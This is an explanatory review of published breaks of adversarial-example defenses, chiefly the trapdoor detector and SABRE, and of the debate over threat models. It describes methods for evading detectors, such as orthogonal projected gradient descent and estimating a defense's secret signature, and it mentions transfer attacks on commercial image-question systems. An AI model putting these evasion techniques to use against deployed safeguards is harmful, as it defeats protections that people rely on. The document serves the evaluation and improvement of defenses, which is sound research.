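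With the threshold set to reject 5% of clean images, the trapdoor detector caught at least 94% of adversarial images from each of six existing attacks on four datasets. When Shan and colleagues raised the confidence setting of Carlini and Wagner's attack to 50, the trapdoor detector still caught at least 97% of the images, while a detector based on local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) caught less than 2%.

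In the basic threat model, attackers had access to the network's weights but not to the detector or the training data. Shan and colleagues distinguished three levels of knowledge about the defense. A "static" adversary doesn't know about the trapdoors, a "skilled" one knows they exist but not what they look like, and an "oracle" knows every detail, including the signature. They tested the defense against all three and took the oracle's results as a lower bound on how well the detector works.

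Their early tests against informed attackers were encouraging. An oracle could train the network to forget the trapdoor and then craft adversarial images against the cleaned network, but those images fooled the original network at most 6.7% of the time.

### Two attacks on the signature

After a conference had accepted the paper, Nicholas Carlini offered to test the defense, and the designers gave him early access to their code. In *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks* (2020), he kept to their L∞ budget of 8/255. He first tried to raise the classifier's loss while lowering the image's similarity to the signature, using a fixed weight to balance the two. This cut the detector's AUC to 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. Shan and colleagues had tried the same formula without success, and Carlini could not explain why it had failed for them.

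A fixed weight can waste the perturbation budget, because the attack may keep making an image less suspicious to the detector when the classifier still labels it correctly, or keep raising the loss on an image that is already misclassified. Carlini therefore switched between the two goals. The attack tried only to evade the detector whenever the image was misclassified, and otherwise tried to fool the classifier in a direction that changed the detector's score as little as possible.

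If g_x is the gradient of the classifier's loss and g_d is the gradient of the similarity score, that direction is

g_x − ( g_x · g_d / ‖g_d‖² ) g_d

For example, if g_x is (2, 2) and g_d is (1, 0), the result is (0, 2). Moving that way raises the loss without, for a small enough step, changing the similarity. (The printed formula divides by ‖g_d‖‖g_x‖, which gives the right direction only if the two gradients have the same length.)

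This attack reduced the AUC to 0.02. With a threshold that rejected 10% of clean images, the detector caught none of the adversarial ones. The work took two and a half hours from first reading the code, and Carlini published a recording of his screen.

He also broke the defense without knowing the signature. An attacker can run an ordinary attack on many images and average the resulting activations. Because the defense makes ordinary adversarial images resemble the trapdoor, this average is an estimate of the signature, which the attacker uses in place of the real one. The estimate should improve as the trapdoors catch ordinary attacks more reliably.

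Shan and colleagues had written that a defender could reset the trapdoor and the detector if attackers compromised them. Resetting them helps against a leak, but not against an attacker who can estimate the new signature the same way they estimated the old one.

### The designers' changes and a later attack

Shan and colleagues described both attacks in the final version of their paper and wrote that the attacks "effectively break" the basic defense. They did not argue that the attacks fell outside the defense's threat model, and they accepted the attacker's computation, up to 10,000 optimization steps, as quite reasonable.

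They made two changes. The detector now compares only a random sample of neurons, which the defender can keep changing, and each label can have several trapdoors. The results for the basic and strengthened versions use different measures, so they aren't all directly comparable:

| Version | Attack | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | Six existing attacks, CIFAR-10 | 94–100% detected |
| Basic | Carlini's improved attack, signature known | 0% detected |
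| Basic | Signature known, MNIST | nearly 90% of attacks succeed |
| Random 5% of neurons | Signature known, MNIST | 40% succeed |
| Random 5% of neurons, several trapdoors | Signature estimated, MNIST | under 40% succeed |

In the last three rows, an attack counts as successful only if it also escapes detection. When the attacker knows the signature, most of the improvement comes from random sampling, since the extra trapdoors had only a slight effect. Shan and colleagues called these results preliminary and expected stronger attacks. Carlini did not test the changes and left open whether a stronger attack could evade them.

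In *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021), Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues, including Carlini, developed his switching method into a general attack on detectors. They say the version of the trapdoor defense they tested used random neurons, but they don't say whether it had several trapdoors per label. Their attacker knew the detector, as the oracle adversary had.

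On CIFAR-10, with the threshold set to reject 5% of clean images, every attack produced its target label and escaped detection. The success rate originally reported at the same perturbation limit was 2%. Bryniarski and colleagues then set the detector to reject half of clean images, which would make it useless in practice, and at least 92% of the attacks still succeeded. (Their text gives over 99.9% for this setting, but their table gives 92% and 93%.) Because they had converted the models to different software, they sent their results to the designers, who confirmed that the images evaded the detector.

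A random choice of neurons is a better secret than a trigger or a signature, because the defender can draw a new one for every image and an old one is of no use to the attacker. It probably failed because the attacker doesn't need to know which neurons the detector will check. If an image's activations differ from the signature across the whole layer, they will usually also differ on a random sample of its neurons.

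## SABRE: gradient-free attacks declared out of scope and a defense revised after each break

The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy accepted SABRE a year after accepting AI-Guardian. SABRE's designers later defended their tests by arguing that a white-box threat model covered only attacks that use gradients. They also changed the defense each time someone broke it.

*Sabre* (Diallo and Patras, 2024) cleans an input in two stages before classifying it. The first is spectral filtering, which generally means splitting a signal into components, from broad shapes to fine detail, and weakening those likely to be noise. A neural network then reconstructs the input from what is left. A summary of Diallo's conference talk describes attackers who know the model's complete architecture and parameters.

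Carlini (2024) writes in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* that SABRE's designers reported an 11% success rate for attacks on CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 8/255.

### Accuracy on a gray square

Some of SABRE's other published results could not have been robust accuracy, whatever the defense did. One was its accuracy at an L∞ budget of 0.5, which lets an attacker turn every test image into the same gray square. The best a classifier can then do is always give the commonest label, which on MNIST is right about 11% of the time. (Carlini gives the limit as 10%, which would be exact if all ten digits were equally common.)

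In *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, a post about the defense, Carlini (2024) writes that the claimed MNIST accuracy at this budget is over 60%. His paper gives 92.66%. GPT-4 estimated the second figure from a screenshot, and although Carlini says he checked it, the two decimal places overstate its precision. Both figures are several times the limit.

The designers answered that an attack won't necessarily find the gray image. This is true of any particular attack. Projected gradient descent (PGD), for example, can search the permitted region without ever reaching gray, which explains how the designers could have measured such high accuracy without making an arithmetic mistake. But robust accuracy depends on the worst image in that region, and the gray image is already known to be a very bad one. An attacker can use it without searching for it or even looking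 at the original image.

The other impossible result was that SABRE was more accurate under attack than without one. One figure in the paper shows 83% accuracy on clean inputs and 94% on attacked ones. The designers explained that the defense removes noise from its inputs, which makes the classifier more accurate. That might be why the measured accuracy rose, but it doesn't make 94% a valid measure of robustness. As Carlini points out, an attack that returned each image unchanged would have been stronger than the attacks in the paper.

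### Four changes to one line

These results suggested that the attacks were faulty, and Carlini went through the code to find out why. He eventually broke four versions of the defense, each time with a very small change to the attack:

| Version of the defense | Change to the attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| First release | Remove a stand-in for the filter's gradient | 0% |
| Rounding added | Add a stand-in for the rounding's gradient | Below baseline levels |
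| Larger revision, late May 2024 | Skip a line of rounding during the attack | 0% |
| Further revision | Reverse the direction of each step | 4% |

The first release ran SABRE's filter inside a wrapper for backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which replaces a component's gradient with that of a stand-in. The filter already had a usable gradient, and the wrapper gave the attack a worse one. The line of code that applies the wrapper doesn't specify a stand-in, which suggests that the wrapper used the identity function.

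For example, suppose a filter replaces two neighboring pixels, x₁ and x₂, with their average, and the classifier's loss is three times the first filtered value minus the second. If the attacker computes the gradient with the identity function in place of the filter, the attacker raises x₁ and lowers x₂ by the same amount, which leaves the average and therefore the loss unchanged. The exact gradient accounts for the averaging. Both filtered values equal (x₁ + x₂)/2, so the loss is x₁ + x₂, and the attacker should raise both pixels.

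Removing the BPDA wrapper changed a line in the defense's own code but did not alter the defense itself, because such a wrapper affects only the gradient calculation and never the predicted label.

The designers replied that their first release had been incomplete, and published new code with a component that rounds values, which the paper had not described. Carlini did not object to a bug in code tidied up for release, but he did object to the new component. The designers said they had left out such details for lack of space and because they weren't fundamental to the method. Carlini answered that if the component was unnecessary, the defense was insecure, and if it was necessary, the paper should have described it. The first break makes this conclusion hard to avoid, because if the defense had 0% accuracy without the rounding, all its robustness would have come from the rounding.

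The added function was meant to be a version of rounding with a usable gradient, but its gradient misled the attack, so this time Carlini had to add a BPDA wrapper. He reports that accuracy fell "below baseline levels", with different results on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

The line he changed suggests a reason for the difference. It sets the number of decimal places from a perturbation limit ε in the defense's settings. Working through the formula, the function rounds to whole numbers when ε is 0.08 or more, and to one decimal place when it is smaller. Assuming that it acts on values between 0 and 1, this has very different effects on the two datasets:

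- **MNIST, ε = 0.3.** Every pixel becomes black or white. An attacker can raise a black pixel from 0 to 0.3, but it still rounds to 0. Only pixels that start between about 0.2 and 0.8 can end up on the other side of 0.5, and most pixels in MNIST are close to pure black or pure white.
- **CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255.** Each value moves to the nearest tenth. An attacker can raise a value from 0.43 to 0.46, which changes the rounded value from 0.4 to 0.5. The rounding has more than tripled the change. If the original values were spread evenly, about 63% of them would be close enough to a rounding boundary for this to work.

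Rounding can therefore remove much of a perturbation on MNIST. Feature squeezing had used black-and-white copies of MNIST images for the same purpose. On CIFAR-10, rounding may itself cause the misclassifications an attacker wants. After the second break, the designers told Carlini that their fix needed another adjustment to work on CIFAR-10.

The formula also depends on the defender choosing the right ε in advance. If the designers reset ε to match each attack budget they tested, each point on a graph of accuracy against budget would measure a different defense.

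Carlini waited six weeks for the adjustment. By his account, he emailed the designers six times and asked the conference's program chairs for help, but received neither code nor a description of the change. He published his first version on 6 May 2024, two weeks before the conference. The designers sent new code later that month. It contained a much larger set of changes, which the paper again did not describe.

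For the third break, he commented out one line while running the attack. This let him search for adversarial images on a slightly simpler copy of the defense, though the images still had to fool the real one. Athalye and colleagues had found that leaving the real component out of the search made their attack on thermometer encoding much weaker, but against SABRE this approach was enough to bring accuracy back to 0%.

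PGD normally moves each pixel in the direction that should raise the loss. For the fourth break, in the version of the paper dated 1 July, Carlini reversed that direction, and accuracy fell to 4%. The attack worked better in reverse because the gradients it was using pointed the wrong way. PGD here uses only the signs of the gradients, so a component that reverses them can ruin the attack even if the gradient values are tiny. An evaluator can catch this by checking whether the loss rises after a small step, as it should if the gradient is correct.

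### A threat model made of methods

*Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* prints the designers' reply word for word. They respond to the paper's criticism of their evaluation but do not contest the four breaks. They mainly argue that two kinds of test Carlini thought they should have run, gradient-free attacks and random noise, were outside their threat model, which consisted of gradient-based white-box attacks. They also explain that by an "adaptive" attack they meant the best of a fixed set of attacks.

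The argument has some merit. Researchers can't test every attack, and gradient attacks are usually the strongest choice against a network whose weights the attacker has. If a paper reports accuracy under five named attacks, other researchers can check those results, and a sixth attack doesn't change them. Taking the best of several attacks is also better than relying on one.

Carlini's answer is that an attacker who has gradients can ignore them, so the white-box set includes gradient-free attacks. To exclude them, the designers would need some reason why an attacker with the weights would be unable to use them, and it is hard to think of one. (An attacker without the weights might have to use such attacks, but that is a different threat model.)

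The boundary of gradient-based attacks is also unclear. PGD usually starts by adding random noise within the budget, so a rule that allows PGD but excludes random noise forbids the attacker to stop after that first step. An attacker can also estimate the gradient without backpropagation by slightly changing each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, one at a time, and measuring how much the loss changes. It is unclear whether an attack that uses this estimate should count as gradient-based, but the classification does not affect the image it produces.

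The gray square raises the same problem. With an L∞ budget of 0.5, PGD may start from it on every image. An attacker could take one step from there and keep whichever of the two images worked better. This would ordinarily be called a gradient-based attack, and it would leave accuracy no higher than the gray square alone does.

An "adaptive" attack chosen as the best of a fixed set can still be poor if every attack in the set has the same fault. Several gradient attacks that run through the same bad stand-in can all fail together, and choosing the best of them doesn't help much. Gradient-free attacks and random noise would have been useful here because they don't depend on the stand-in. If either had beaten PGD, that would have been a sign of masked gradients.

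A defender could still claim robustness only to a list of attack methods, but the paper would have to describe this as a claim about unskilled attackers. Calling it white-box robustness would mislead readers, who take that term to cover any attacker who has the weights.

Carlini's attacks on SABRE fall within the threat model, even as the designers describe it in their reply, because they were white-box and used gradients. The first was the designers' own attack with one line corrected. Whether the breaks were fair therefore doesn't depend on the disagreement about methods. If every gradient-free attack were ruled out, the first release would still have 0% accuracy.

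### Which version counts

Revising a defense after a break is normal, and breaking the old version doesn't refute a claim about the new one. After Carlini broke the trapdoor defense, its designers reported results for the basic and strengthened versions separately, so readers could see which version each attack defeated.

SABRE's code changed while its conference paper stayed the same. The designers presented the new components as parts of the existing defense that were missing from the first release, so the paper's claim seemed to apply to each new version. If that were allowed, no attack on any version could refute the claim, because the designers could always reply that the attacked version was incomplete.

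SABRE's designers could reply, much as Kannan and colleagues did about adversarial logit pairing, that the published figures may have come from a fuller version than the one they first released. If so, the 0% result doesn't directly test the 11% attack success rate. But the paper didn't describe the rounding missing from that release, so a reader who built SABRE from the paper couldn't have known to include it. The first break therefore counts against the published method as well as the code.

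The later breaks count against the later versions. Each revision had stopped the previous attack, but each time a small correction was enough to make an attack work again. One would expect this if the revisions interfered with the attack's gradients but left most of the adversarial examples in place. The breaks weaken the case for trusting a fifth version without new tests, though they don't show that every possible revision must fail, and the fourth break left 4% accuracy instead of zero.

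It would be unreasonable to expect Carlini to keep testing revisions. He needed the code or a full description to test one, and for six weeks he had neither. He wrote in his post that he was tired of the whole affair and that there was nothing new to learn from the third break. The designers knew what they had changed, so they were better placed to test each version before offering it as a fix. They could have rerun the earlier attacks, checked the new component's gradients, and tried an attack that bypassed the component.

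The account of the emails and the delay comes from Carlini, and the designers may remember it differently. The breaks depend much less on his word, because his post prints the first two code changes, and anyone with the matching version of the repository can make the same edit and run the test.

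## How the cases compare

This table lists one defense from each of the ten cases. The fourth column gives the limit that was disputed, or that would have been disputed if the designers had objected.

| Defense | Claimed attacker | What the attack used | Limit in dispute | Designers' response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | Has the weights | The original attack with rescaled logits | Knowledge of the defense | Conceded that attackers can evade it |
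| Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) | White-box in one test, otherwise unstated | High-confidence examples that ignored the detector | Whether a claim existed | Said privately that they had not meant it as a defense |
| Thermometer encoding | White-box | An approximate gradient | Method | No known published reply |
| Image quilting | Unaware of the defense in the tests, informed in the introduction | Full knowledge of the transformation | Knowledge of the defense | Said privately that it may be stronger if attackers lack the exact details |
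| Guided denoiser | Has the classifier's weights, but unaware of the denoiser according to a footnote | Gradients through the denoiser | Knowledge of the defense | No known objection |
| Random resizing | Knows the range of random patterns | Gradients averaged over random draws | Computation | No known objection |
| Adversarial logit pairing | White-box, targeted, changes up to 16/255 | The same budget with up to 1,000 steps | Computation, and which model counts | Said privately that their figures came from other models |
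| Madry MNIST model | White-box, changes up to 0.3 | Larger changes to fewer pixels | Perturbation | No known reply |
| AI-Guardian | Has the weights but not the trigger | Queries that revealed the secrets | Knowledge of the scores | Acknowledged the break, but one designer objected that it needs the scores |
| SABRE | White-box | The designers' own attack with one line corrected | Method | Called gradient-free attacks out of scope and revised the defense |

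Four of the ten disputes concern what the attacker knows, and only one concerns how much the attacker may change the input. Anyone can check whether an attack stays within a numerical perturbation limit, but designers describe the attacker's knowledge in terms such as "white-box", whose meaning varied from paper to paper.

Few of the designers accused the attackers of violating a stated threat model. Sharma and Chen, the only attackers in the table who exceeded a stated perturbation limit, acknowledged doing so. The two sides mostly disagreed about what the designers had claimed.

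### A test for new disputes

The cases suggest four steps for judging a new dispute, in this order:

1. Find the exact claim.
2. Check the attack against every limit stated in the claim.
3. If a limit is unstated, work out what the paper's wording and experiments implied before the attack appeared.
4. Say which claims fall and which survive.

A paper often makes several claims of different breadth. It may claim robustness to white-box attacks in the abstract but report results only for attackers who ignore the defense. Each claim has to be judged separately, so it helps to copy out the sentences and note the accuracy, dataset, perturbation budget, attacker's knowledge, and version of the model that the figures describe.

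An attack has to respect all of a defense's stated limits at once. The cases of AI-Guardian and SABRE showed that a secret isn't protected if an attacker can work it out within those limits, and that a list of attack methods usually doesn't restrict the attacker to those methods.

The third step is the hardest because a paper's experiments can show that the defense's designers allowed a kind of attack, but seldom that they excluded one. For example, the feature squeezing tests show that its threat model allowed heavily altered images, but testing logit pairing with ten-step attacks didn't limit attackers to ten steps. A limit first stated after an attack has broken the defense is part of a new claim. When a threat model's wording has two reasonable readings, it is fair to judge the attack under each.

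Suppose the designers of an image filter claim 70% white-box accuracy at an L∞ budget of 8/255, but they attacked only the classifier behind the filter. Someone then attacks the filter and classifier together, and accuracy falls to 12% at the same budget. The 70% is still a valid measurement of accuracy against attackers who ignore the filter, but the white-box claim is false. If the attack had needed a budget of 12/255, it would not have refuted either one.

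### What the published guidance says

In their 2019 guidelines, Carlini and colleagues call the threat model "an integral component of the defense itself". They ask defenders to state it and attackers to keep to it. The right threat model depends on why someone is studying the defense. For example, they expect testing a spam filter against attackers who can't access the model to look very different from worst-case testing of a self-driving car's vision system.

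Their checklist covers several of the problems in the table. Designers should attack the full defense end to end, which the denoiser's designers had not done. They should check that doubling the number of attack steps doesn't help the attacker, and they should release the model they evaluated. Either precaution would have settled much of the argument over logit pairing. They should also confirm that accuracy falls to the level of guessing when the attacker may make very large changes to the input. The published results for AI-Guardian and SABRE failed this check four and five years, respectively, after the guidelines appeared.

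Carlini and colleagues warn that a useless defense could pass every item on the checklist. They also say that some of the strongest defenses, including adversarial training as Mądry and colleagues practiced it, don't satisfy every item.

The 2020 study by Tramèr and colleagues produced much less argument. All thirteen defenses claimed white-box robustness to changes of limited size, and the attackers kept to each defense's stated threat model. Before submitting their paper, they also offered the designers code or adversarial images to check. The designers of twelve of the defenses acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the designers of the other didn't reply.

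Some of these attacks used queries where gradients worked badly, an approach SABRE's designers later called out of scope. Tramèr and colleagues reported no such objection in 2020. They chose the thirteen defenses to illustrate different ideas, so the sample isn't random, but they say they didn't drop any after seeing the results.

Tramèr and colleagues count the share of defenses tested with adaptive attacks as rising from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. "Nearly all" is a little generous for their own sample. Carlini (2020) says in a blog post about the study, *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, that three of the thirteen papers had no adaptive attack. In the others, researchers often reused an attack written for an earlier defense without considering how to change it for the new one. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques to break the defenses.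 They left open the possibility that some of the underlying ideas might improve robustness, if stronger tests support the claim.

### Which attackers are worth studying

Some researchers want defenders to aim at a precise white-box attacker, and others want them to start from what real attackers do.

Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, argue for white-box tests. They think academic research should mainly look for lasting insights into robustness and leave the immediate protection of products to others. White-box attacks suit this aim because they are the strongest available, so they give the most accurate estimate of robustness. They also expose defenses that rely on secrecy. Some companies, for example, updated their language models to resist a published attack, but without white-box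 access, outsiders can't tell whether the models became more robust or merely harder to attack.

The opposing case goes back to *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018). Gilmer, Adams and colleagues looked for a real product whose attackers would need changes too small for anyone to notice, and found no compelling example. An attacker who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over, and someone who illegally streams a boxing match can crop the picture or add a border because the viewers don't mind.

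Gilmer and colleagues also tried less restricted attacks on the Madry MNIST model. When they changed only background pixels, leaving the digit easy to read, accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle caused misclassifications after a median of six queries, without access to the weights.

The line-drawing attacker knows much less than a white-box attacker but is allowed to change the image much more, so the model's robust accuracy within its limit of 0.3 does not bound its accuracy against drawn lines. White-box testing, which people sometimes defend as a study of the worst case, covers the worst case only among the permitted changes.

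In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues argue that actual attackers use simple tactics, and that security practitioners have therefore not made defenses against adversarial examples a priority. In slides for a talk on the paper, Apruzzese and colleagues report finding no incident involving gradients in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. They then examined phishing pages that had left a security company's detector uncertain, about 9,000 of them in July 2022 alone. Most were unlike anything in the training data, and some of the rest used tricks known for decades.

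They also studied a 2021 contest in which teams tried to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winners used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Query counts leave out human effort, which may be the larger burden for a real attacker.

On one of their last slides, they ask whether real attackers compute gradients and answer, "We cannot prove it (yet)." The lack of known incidents is only weak evidence that attackers don't, because a company that fails to detect an adversarial image may never learn that it received one.

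More recent papers continue the argument:

- *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies it to systems that detect network intrusions. Real attackers of these systems don't have the model's gradients, and most defenses against gradient attacks cost a lot for little benefit.
- Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, extend it to certified classifiers. The usual certificates are unlikely to cover rotations or shifts of an image, and a company that trusts the word "guarantee" may skip other precautions. They want researchers to start from particular applications.
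- *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who doesn't use gradients. Such an attacker could try random changes and keep the best one, in much the same kind of search.

The malware example suggests that "real attackers don't compute gradients" is a poor reason to skip a gradient attack. Gradients help an evaluator find adversarial inputs faster, but an attacker may find the same inputs by trial and error.

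Realistic assumptions about attackers also don't remove the need for a strong test. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a plot from the logit pairing paper that is meant to help someone choose a model. According to the plot, logit pairing is worth using instead of an undefended network if attackers are present at least 7.1% of the time. If a defense loses g points of accuracy on clean images and gains d points on attacked ones, the break-even share of attacks is

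p = g / (g + d)

The plot relied on the ten-step attack, under which logit pairing kept 27.9% accuracy. If the undefended network kept none, d is 27.9, and a break-even share of 7.1% implies that g is about 2.1. If we instead use the 0.6% accuracy that the released model kept under the longer attack, d falls to 0.6 and the break-even share rises to about 78%, though this is only an illustration because the released model was a different network. A realistic estimate of how often attackers appear is of little use if the accuracy under attack is wrong.

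What counts as realistic can change too. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, including Tramèr, attacked commercial AI systems that answer questions about images in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026). They altered images using ordinary projected gradient descent (PGD) on publicly available models, then tried those images on the commercial systems. In hundreds of attempts to make the systems misidentify people or miss sexual content, success rates ranged from 22% to 100% across six systems. In the misidentification attacks, the altered picture has to look ordinary because the aim is to make a person trust the system's false answer about it.

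This attack comes close to the example that Gilmer and colleagues couldn't find in 2018. But the attacker chooses the picture, and the viewer has no original to compare it with, so the change only has to avoid looking suspicious, which doesn't determine a value of ε. The attack does show that people without a system's weights can compute useful gradients on another model, though it is not evidence that criminals are doing so.

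These researchers agree more than their papers' titles suggest. In his 2020 post, Carlini complains that reviewers reject good papers with restricted threat models and favor papers that claim robustness to everything. He would let defenders choose a narrow threat model, but not choose which attack others use within it. Apruzzese and colleagues likewise see value in defenses that work only against attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are more common. Goodfellow co-wrote both the paper by Gilmer and colleagues and the 2019 guidelines.

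The 2019 guidelines reject outright any threat model in which the attacker is unaware of the defense, while Gilmer and colleagues leave some room for it. A detector that catches only the current attack could be useful to a defender who can retrain after each new one. Gilmer and colleagues suggest that clearer rules on such points might have prevented the dispute over the detectors that Carlini and Wagner broke in 2017.

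A defender could satisfy most people on both sides by reporting a white-box result at a fixed budget and a separate result against a specified real-world attacker. Other researchers can use the first to check the claim, and a company can use the second to help decide whether to use the defense.

### Who wrote the record

A few people produced much of this evidence. Carlini wrote or co-wrote the main attack on eight of the ten defenses in the table, and Athalye co-wrote the attack on one of the other two. Gilmer and colleagues counted 18 defenses that three earlier studies had weakened, and Carlini and Wagner co-wrote all three studies.

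The attacks are easier to check than the designers' replies. Other researchers can rerun an attack and measure the images, and separate groups also found weaknesses in LID, logit pairing and diffusion purification. But the replies about LID, image quilting, logit pairing and SABRE are known only from the attackers' papers. The reply about SABRE appears in full, while the others are short summaries of private messages, and the designers might have put their case more strongly. "No known objection" in the table could mean that the designers agreed, or only that they never answered in public.

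Publishing habits may contribute to this. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, classified 1,162 papers cited in 16 surveys of AI security and privacy and found 644 on attacks and 518 on defenses. In security venues, 189 were on attacks and 90 on defenses. Zhang argues that an attacker needs only one success, while a defender's claim is implicitly universal. This fairly describes how readers treat defenses, but defenders can narrow their claims by stating limits.

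Carlini sees a similar problem with incentives. Designers who spend six months on a defense and then break it themselves have little chance of publishing the result, so outsiders end up breaking the defenses, which can take a lot of work. According to the 2019 guidelines, Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding the 2018 defenses as testing them.
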